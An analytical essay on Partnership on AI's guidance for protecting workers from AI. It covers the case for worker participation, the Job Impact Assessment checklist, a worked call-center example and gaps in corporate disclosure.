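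Another reason to involve workers is adoption. Bell told Partnership on AI (PAI) that workers who help create a product are more invested in it, more likely to use it and better able to report how well it fits their work. Thalia Khan, who writes about labor for PAI, made the same case in a December 2025 PAI post on who determines the future of work. She cited a Wharton report's finding that productivity gains from AI depend on employees' interest and buy-in.

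Both are reasons for a business to consult workers, but they hold only while workers' interests align with profits. The warehouse that timed bathroom breaks did not need its workers' enthusiasm, because people who ignored the software could lose their jobs. Its managers might have learned from workers that the pace led to unsafe lifting and still have decided that the extra output was worth it. A company can even use what workers know to replace them. Partnership on AI gives the example of customer service agents, whose recorded calls are used as training data for automated customer service, which can reduce demand for the agents. It also acknowledges that companies actively seek some of the effects on its list of risks because they are profitable.

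The remaining reason to listen to workers is that they bear the harm. It is the only one of the three that doesn't depend on whether listening to them makes money, so it still holds when a profitable system injures people. An economist might object that workers are already compensated, because employers have to pay more to fill unpleasant or dangerous jobs. Bell replies that this works only if workers know about the harm in advance and have other jobs to go to. Many do not, especially where a few employers dominate the local labor market.

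It is less clear how much power this reason justifies. Customers and shareholders also have something at stake, and the law often protects people from harm without giving them a vote. A government could, for example, limit the pace of warehouse work. But a general rule won't cover many of the problems in a particular warehouse, and enforcing it depends on someone there being able to complain safely. The argument from harm is therefore strongest for a right to refuse dangerous or degrading uses of AI, and weaker for a right to decide which software the company buys when the choice makes little difference to staff.

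### From being asked to being able to stop a project

Employers can give workers very different amounts of influence and call all of it participation. At the low end, a company surveys its staff and then does what it likes. It may instead ask workers to test a nearly finished product, as the African company did. The annotators got bugs fixed, improved the tool and felt that developers took them seriously, but nobody had asked them which problem the software should solve. Workers have more influence if they help choose that problem and then shape the design and the rules for using it, and they have the most if they can stop the project.

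In the list of signals in its Guidelines, Partnership on AI writes that workers need enough decision-making power to steer projects and, if necessary, end them when nobody can remove or reduce an unacceptable harm. In its recommendations to developers, it asks only that companies take workers seriously on the need to end a project, and a company can take an objection seriously and still overrule it.

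Weak participation can also be worse than none. PAI warns that consultation may cover up problems "with a veneer of worker credibility" if workers lack real power and protection from retaliation. For example, a warehouse could ask its staff only what color the pace display should be, then truthfully say that it had designed the system with workers. Anyone who later objected to the pace would have a harder time being heard. The Roosevelt Institute's *Democratically Deploying AI Means Letting Labor Lead* adds that even unions often get a say too late for it to matter. It cites Ylonda Sherrod, a Mississippi call center worker with 20 years' experience, who now has to manage an AI assistant that nudges her about how to talk to customers.

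### Unions, user research and company boards

Bell told the GovAI audience that workers could gain influence through unions and other worker organizations, user research, and corporate governance. Unions are the most familiar of these channels and the only ones that can readily penalize an employer who refuses to listen.

Her example in 2023 was the strike by Hollywood's screenwriters. She told The Fulcrum that the Writers Guild was using its members' expertise to find terms acceptable to both sides, and did not want to ban AI. The strike ended that September, after nearly five months, with a three-year contract that largely fits her description. The contract gave writers control over how AI entered their work. Studios could not treat AI output as a writer's work or require writers to use AI, and they had to disclose when material they gave writers came from AI. Writers could still use AI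 if the studio agreed. The two sides left open whether studios could train AI on existing scripts.

Bell's other example was Unite Here, the hotel workers' union. Hotels use apps to tell housekeepers which room to clean next. Housekeepers liked some of what the apps did, but the order of rooms often made no sense to experienced housekeepers. The union began working with a professor at Carnegie Mellon University on something better. This is closer to what Bell hopes for than the strike was, because workers identified the problem and technologists helped them solve it. It is unclear how much the project has changed the apps that hotels use. In late 2023, Unite Here's Las Vegas affiliate won contracts that require casino companies to give notice of new technology and to pay severance to people who lose their jobs to it. Those terms are valuable, but they don't fix the order in which the apps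 assign rooms.

Most workers have no union. Bell conceded in 2021 that unionization was at a historic low worldwide, so workers might enter these conversations from a weak position. PAI asks employers to stay neutral when their workers organize, which would help somewhat, but the employers most likely to agree are probably not the ones whose workers need it most. TechEquity's *Take the Mic* (2025) describes other arrangements, including some for workers not yet in unions and some designed for digital technology.

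User research can reach workers who have no union. Developers already test products on people who resemble their eventual users, and Bell wants those people to be able to say that a feature goes too far. The weakness is that the developer still decides, and its customers are the managers who buy the software. A tester in one company also has no power over how other employers will use it.

Changes to company governance could give workers more lasting power. Bell mentioned cooperatives, which workers own, and codetermination, under which workers share in management decisions. She also mentioned shadow boards, which let executives hear what workers think of a product but need not give workers any control. She admitted that people had worked out this approach less fully for AI. The best developed example comes from Germany, where workers have some of the strongest rights in data protection and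 management decisions. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* uses Deutsche Telekom to show how collective bargaining in Germany can support AI that complements workers' skills. An American employer could copy the company's procedures, but its workers would have much less leverage without the legal rights that German workers have.

All of these routes favor people who already have jobs. A union negotiating over AI may reasonably protect its current members by accepting fewer new hires, which does the members little harm but shuts out people who would have joined the profession later. Partnership on AI sensibly advises consulting potential new entrants too, and paying them for their time, but future entrants have no organization and often don't yet know they will enter the profession. Apprentices, students and people looking for work could speak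 for some of them, but they would still need a share of the decision, because current workers could otherwise outvote them every time.

### Whether consulting workers changes outcomes

Evidence from the past two years suggests that consulting workers can be good for business, but little of it shows whether consultation prevents harm. In June 2026, Khan described two case studies for Partnership on AI, based on interviews with two leaders each at IBM and EXL, a data and AI company with more than 65,000 employees. IBM had interviewed employees about how they would want AI used in their jobs. Khan reports that employees are likely to share their views when leaders show they are open to hearing them, and that encouraging people to experiment makes them more likely to adopt AI. EXL surveyed 5,500 employees about its rules for using AI. Khan's main finding from EXL is that clear rules improve both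 compliance and innovation.

These results are relevant to Bell's first two reasons but barely to the third. Compliance with a company's rules is useful to the company, but it doesn't measure how much influence employees had over those rules. The accounts also come from the people responsible for the programs. Khan's December 2025 post for Partnership on AI gives a sense of what was at stake for employees. Themes in learning sessions with corporate responsibility leaders included deep concern about job security and about how much more efficient people would have to become, along with some hope that AI would take over menial tasks. Listening to those fears is a start, but a company can address them only through its decisions about staffing and workloads.

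Some unions have secured enforceable commitments on AI, which surveys do not produce. Partnership on AI's *Seeking Worker Input in the Use of AI* covers three unions that won AI-related job protections for about 30,000 people across the United States, Italy and Ireland. Khan also points to a German actors' union that negotiated an agreement to protect its members from losing work to generative AI. These protections do not guarantee that jobs will be saved, and PAI concludes that labor leaders may need outside help to design adequate long-term protection against displacement.

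Two other findings support Bell's view but don't settle the matter. According to Tech Brew, workers who have less say in AI adoption report lower job satisfaction, but employers who consult their staff may also pay them better and treat them better in other ways, which could explain the difference. Data & Society (2023) found evidence from several fields that public participation, when done right, helps avert harm from new projects. That evidence is about the public in general, though, and residents who object to a project, unlike workers, don't usually risk being fired for it.

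Researchers could run a fairer test by following one company as it introduced the same tool at many sites, with workers at some sites able to set the pace or reject features. They could then compare injuries, turnover, pay and staffing. They would also need to count the people each site stopped hiring, because a survey of the remaining staff would miss them.

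## Treating harm to workers as part of responsible AI

At the end of the 2021 webinar, Korinek asked what an AI developer in the audience should do next. According to GovAI's transcript, Bell said they should push for economic impact to become a fundamental part of AI ethics. She said that people were, for whatever reason, leaving it out of discussions of AI ethics. Klinova added that few people yet accepted that developers were responsible for how their products affected jobs.

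If harm to workers is part of AI ethics, a company should look for it before release, as it might look for racial bias, and act on what it finds. A company can usually fix a biased hiring tool and still sell it, but lower labor costs may be the whole reason a customer wants a product. Bell and her colleagues therefore needed a way to measure the harm and a rule for deciding when it is too much.

### From company targets to a checklist

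Partnership on AI (PAI) first proposed "shared prosperity targets", commitments by AI companies to create good jobs and not destroy them. *Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity*, the May 2021 agenda that proposed them, observed that influential organizations had published principles about sharing AI's gains broadly, but as far as PAI knew, none had turned them into targets outsiders could verify. Bell was the agenda's lead editor and wrote several chapters. Klinova, who led the project, and Avital Balwit of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute also each wrote several.

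PAI wanted a proxy for a company's effect on jobs that would work like a carbon target, an analogy it credits to a 2019 talk by Acemoglu. No company can work out its own effect on the global temperature, but it can count its emissions. One candidate for the jobs proxy was labor's share, which is what a company pays its workers divided by the value it adds. Suppose a company adds $100 million of value and pays $60 million in wages, and AI then raises those figures to $120 million and $66 million. Its workers earn more in total, but their share has fallen from 60 to 55 percent. PAI wanted companies to report such figures separately for different groups of workers, since executives' pay could hide a fall for everyone else. It also wanted them to include suppliers, because a company can improve its own figure by outsourcing its worst-paid work.

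The analogy to carbon emissions has limits. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, but losing a job is worse in a town with no other jobs. Much of a developer's effect on jobs also happens at its customers' workplaces, where the developer has little data. PAI compared these effects to "Scope 3" emissions, the indirect emissions along a company's value chain, and did not settle which of them a company should be responsible for. Bell told the GovAI audience that getting the metrics right would be the biggest challenge, because they had to be rigorous but also usable by companies without their own economists.

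The June 2023 Guidelines contain a checklist but set no numerical target for jobs. Klinova, Bell and Sonam Jindal, who made up the labor team at Partnership on AI (PAI), wrote them with guidance from a steering committee. Its members included Acemoglu, Korinek, an adviser to the AFL-CIO union federation, and staff from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind, Intel and IBM. PAI cautions that the text does not represent the views of any one member.

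This was a big change, because a target commits a company to a result that outsiders can check. The checklist is much easier to use and helps a company notice problems, but it is much harder to hold a company to because it doesn't commit the company to anything. PAI describes the analysis as "not prescriptive".

### How the assessment works

PAI calls the procedure a Job Impact Assessment. It uses 10 signals of opportunity, such as creating new paid tasks, and 18 signals of risk, such as cutting into workers' breaks. The company works through three steps:

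1. It checks the AI system against all 28 signals and marks a signal as present if its likelihood is anything but zero. If in doubt, it marks the signal as present. It notes which signals don't apply and writes down the reason for each answer.
2. It records who stands to gain and who stands to lose, by skill, location and demographic group, and how that might change over time.
3. It repeats the exercise for the markets it buys from and sells to, so as to include effects on suppliers, clients and competitors.

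The Partnership on AI wants companies to assess a system's effects on workers together with affected workers and outside experts, and to repeat the assessment as the product develops. The assessment assumes the system works as intended, so companies should look for malfunction and misuse separately.

PAI sets fairly strict rules for how the company then responds to the results. Benefits do not offset risks, so higher pay for a warehouse's engineers can't cancel out injuries to its pickers. Each risk needs its own mitigation, which may mean removing it, reducing it or compensating the people it harms. The company prioritizes risks by severity first and likelihood second. PAI follows the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, which base severity on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to undo.

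When groups' interests conflict, PAI gives the most weight to the most vulnerable group with the least power over the decision. If software helps supervisors set targets for their staff, the staff's interests take priority over the supervisors'. If a company can't find an effective way to mitigate a risk, PAI regards that as a strong reason to change the project, but not an automatic reason to stop it. If a system shows no signal of opportunity, PAI considers any risk it poses unjustified.

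### Two tools in a call center

Suppose a call center agent's job, weighted by importance to the final output, is 40 percent answering routine questions, 45 percent handling complaints and 15 percent writing notes after calls. The company is considering two generative AI tools. A note-writing tool would produce 80 percent of the notes, removing 12 percent of the job (0.8 × 15). A chatbot would answer half of the routine questions, removing 20 percent (0.5 × 40).

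Both tools exceed PAI's 10 percent threshold for task elimination, but only the chatbot takes over core work. PAI's guidance is unclear about the note-writer, because the signal's title refers to core tasks while the threshold counts a job's tasks in general. A cautious assessor would mark the signal as present. The result also depends heavily on the weight given to each task. If a manager decided that notes were only 12 percent of the job, the note-writer would remove 9.6 percent of the job and fall below the threshold.

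Assume that the weights also match how agents spend their time. The two tools then compare as follows on five of the risk signals:

| Risk signal | Note-writer | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminates core tasks | 12 percent of the job, all of it chores | 20 percent of the job, all of it core |
| Moves paid work to unpaid people | Unlikely | Yes, callers serve themselves |
| Makes the remaining work harder | Complaints stay at 53 percent of time with customers | Complaints rise from 53 to 69 percent |
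| Enables detailed monitoring | Yes, if it records everything agents say | Possible |
| Uses workers' data without consent or pay | Yes, if trained on their calls | Yes, if trained on their calls |

The company can deal with most of the risks from the note-writer cheaply. It can delete each recording once the agent has approved the note, keep the recordings out of performance reviews, and ask agents for consent and pay them before using their calls as training data. It should also check whether writing notes gave agents a short rest between calls and, if so, replace that time with a real break.

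The chatbot is harder to fix. The company could send some easy calls to agents on purpose, or pay them more for the harder mix of calls. But if customers don't call more often, the company will need 20 percent fewer hours from its agents. It could keep everyone on a four-day week at the same weekly pay, which is close to PAI's example of sharing productivity gains. Most companies buying a chatbot to save money probably wouldn't do that. Customers would still benefit from faster answers, but under PAI's rules that benefit doesn't excuse the company from doing something for the agents.

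### What PAI asks of developers and deployers

PAI recommends 15 practices for developers and 17 for deployers. It says both groups should publicly commit to disclosing severe labor risks, run the assessment with workers, explain their systems to the people affected, and let workers opt out of data collection. They should also pay the people who label their training data more than the local living wage.

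Developers have some extra duties because their products are used in many places. Where workers have few legal protections, PAI suggests that developers vet customers, restrict uses by contract or block the product in certain places. It also encourages them to make following the Guidelines a condition of sale. Deployers control wages and hours, so PAI asks them to share productivity gains, pay for the extra work of correcting AI's mistakes, and give workers a human to appeal to. It also asks them to prefer vendors that follow the Guidelines. If enough developers and deployers chose their customers and vendors this way, they would put pressure on each other to follow the Guidelines, but the first companies to do so would risk losing business.

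Each company chooses how severe a risk must be before disclosing it, and explains the choice. Alternatively, it can set a financial threshold and disclose every risk signal for any system that exceeds it. PAI offers figures only as illustrations. A developer might disclose when the expected return on deploying a system is more than 10 times the investment, or when it spent over $1 million on computing and data labeling to train the system. A deployer might use the same tenfold return, or disclose once many small AI projects have together cut costs or raised revenue by more than 5 percent.

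In 2026 the $1 million figure would cover every leading AI model, since each costs far more to train. It could easily miss a startup that builds a call center chatbot on another company's model. The model's developer would disclose risks that apply to almost any office job, while the startup, which knows whose work its product does, might disclose nothing.

The deployers' thresholds have a similar gap. Suppose the chatbot costs $200,000 a year and saves $1 million in wages, a return well below tenfold. A call center company with total costs of $6 million would disclose, because the net saving of $800,000 is about 13 percent of its costs. For a bank with costs of $1 billion, the same saving is less than 0.1 percent, so 20 people could lose their jobs there without any disclosure.

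Financial thresholds also overlook harm from AI systems that make no money. CECP's *Chief Executives for Corporate Purpose and Partners Lead Cross-Sector Collaboration* (2025), a press release from a business network that works with PAI, cites an MIT study in which 95 percent of corporate AI pilots produced no measurable savings or profit. A monitoring system that saves no money can still make the workers it watches miserable. A threshold based on the severity of harm would be better, if companies set it honestly.

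### Problems with the method

A company that follows the instruction to mark every doubt as present will flag almost everything, because hardly any workplace software has zero chance of reducing someone's autonomy or job satisfaction. This is defensible in a first screening, where missing a serious harm is worse than investigating a false alarm, and PAI intends the signals to show where deeper analysis is needed. But the number of signals is then a poor measure of how harmful a system is, and the main task is to rank them by severity. PAI defines severity but provides no scale for it, so two honest companies could rank the same risks very differently.

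The same instruction weakens one of PAI's strictest rules, the one against systems with no signal of opportunity. Almost any product has some chance of making workers more productive or customers better off, so almost any product will show such a signal, and the rule will rarely exclude one. PAI doesn't count gains from harder work, but this makes the rule only slightly stricter.

A deeper problem is that PAI refuses to allow a "net benefit" but makes a judgment about net benefit itself. It writes that calculating consumer gains per job lost would sharpen debate about whether an AI system is worthwhile. As an example, it cites US tariffs on tires, which cost consumers about $900,000 for each job saved, and finds it implausible that the tariffs were worth it.

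The two positions are compatible if they answer different questions. A city may decide that a new railway is worth building and still owe money to the people whose homes it demolishes. Likewise, consumer gains might justify introducing an AI system, but the company still has to help the workers who lose their jobs. If consumers really gain $900,000 per job lost, there is plenty of money to compensate each worker, and failing to do so is hard to excuse. But PAI doesn't clearly explain what should happen when the gains are enormous and no adequate mitigation exists, as with a cheap medical system that saves many lives and ruins a few hundred careers. Refusing to add up benefits and harms doesn't settle whether to introduce that system, and most people would probably want it anyway.

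The method also relies on companies to judge themselves. The 2021 agenda required verifiable targets and considered outside certifiers like those for Fairtrade goods, but the Guidelines require no audit. Some of the companies that Partnership on AI advises also founded it, and it lists OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple among its partners, so their influence may have softened the Guidelines. Because the Guidelines are voluntary, any of these companies can support them and skip the demands it dislikes, such as neutrality toward unions.

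Andrew Kortina, a member of the steering committee and a co-founder of the payments company Venmo, doubted that good guidance would be enough. He wrote in his endorsement that the easiest way for corporations to benefit from AI would be to employ fewer people, and he hoped that policymakers were considering how to redistribute profits to displaced workers.

### The case for self-regulation

Seamans was more hopeful. He had expected few AI startups to have adopted ethical principles for AI, but about 60 percent of those he and his colleagues surveyed said they had. Startups that worked closely with a large technology company were much more likely to have principles, so he suggested persuading the large companies first and letting the smaller ones follow. The evidence is only correlational, but if he is right, PAI's closeness to big companies is an advantage as well as a danger.

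However, a company can adopt principles with little effort. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI Transparency Gap* (2025) found that AI principles were becoming more common but that details of how companies put them into practice were still hard to find. The Alliance's coalition of investors had contacted 76 companies since 2022, and 52 responded in some way. Disclosure of principles rose along with this pressure, and some companies said the coalition had led them to publish or to publish sooner. This supports Seamans's view that companies will adopt voluntary standards when someone important asks them to, but it doesn't show that they treat anyone differently afterwards.

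Seamans also thought that customers might pay more for products that treat workers well, as he does for eggs from well-treated hens. Bell replied that the evidence was mixed, though some people do shop this way. The comparison works poorly for workplace AI because the buyer is often an executive who wants to cut costs, and a customer calling about a lost parcel has no say in which software the company uses.

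Government is a more promising customer. Under Seamans's proposal to buy only from companies that adopt PAI's framework, officials could ask vendors for a completed Job Impact Assessment. But if officials preferred vendors that reported fewer risk signals, they would reward those that looked least carefully for risks. To avoid this, they would need to use an independent auditor or judge vendors on the quality of their mitigations.

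### Adoption and disclosure so far

No company appears to have publicly reported carrying out a Job Impact Assessment, more than three years after PAI published the method. But staff at OpenAI and Intel praised the Guidelines at their launch and offered to help refine or test them, and United for Respect, a worker organization, hoped to use them to evaluate employers.

The work with IBM and EXL on listening to employees comes closest to adoption. Bell co-wrote both case studies, according to Partnership on AI's *Resource Library*. IBM interviewed only "a select group of employees", according to Partnership on AI's *How IBM’s Responsible Technology Team Created Multiple Avenues for Employee Feedback*. CECP also released a scorecard in 2025 that draws partly on the Guidelines. Companies use it to rate themselves in five areas, which include employee safety, feedback and transparency but not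 how many people keep their jobs.

Leading developers disclose more about labor than they did in 2021, but they mostly discuss possible effects across the whole economy. Partnership on AI's *Improving Labor Transparency in AI through Worker Inclusion* criticized AI transparency efforts in 2025 for not covering AI's effects on labor. It named one exception, the document OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023, which discussed the model's potential effects on automation, job quality and inequality.

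By April 2026, Partnership on AI (PAI) had reviewed what 13 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, publish about the effects of their models. According to Smith's summary, *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the review found that more is known than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect the labor market, but that the prevalence of harm remains unknown. PAI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) adds that developers increasingly share information privately, where workers can't see it.

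Anthropic's research illustrates both the progress and the gap. In March 2026 its economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory published a measure of how exposed different jobs are to AI, using data on how people use its Claude models. About 30 percent of workers, such as cooks and mechanics, had almost no exposure, according to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog. According to the same blog, in June Anthropic committed $350 million, including a $200 million research fund, and published policy proposals tied to the level of unemployment. This work is useful for governments planning ahead, but a call center agent can't learn from it whether her employer's new tool will eliminate her job, which is the sort of question a Job Impact Assessment addresses.

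Companies in general disclose even less. According to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, 72 percent of the companies in a study by UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation reported no AI impact assessment of any kind, though some may have done one without publishing it. While 31 percent claimed to have AI training programs, only 12 percent offered structured training.

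Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft published in July for testing, suggests that companies report their effects on the number and quality of jobs, along with any metrics and targets they use. This revives part of the 2021 plan, but each company chooses its own targets and may have none. The draft creates no new requirements and covers only "material" information, which could reasonably influence the decisions of a report's main readers.

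How a company reports layoffs depends largely on who the report is for. In a report for investors, it could describe 2,000 layoffs only as a cost saving if they had no other important effect on its finances. European sustainability rules also cover effects on people, so a company subject to them would have to report the layoffs as a harm to workers if the effect was material.
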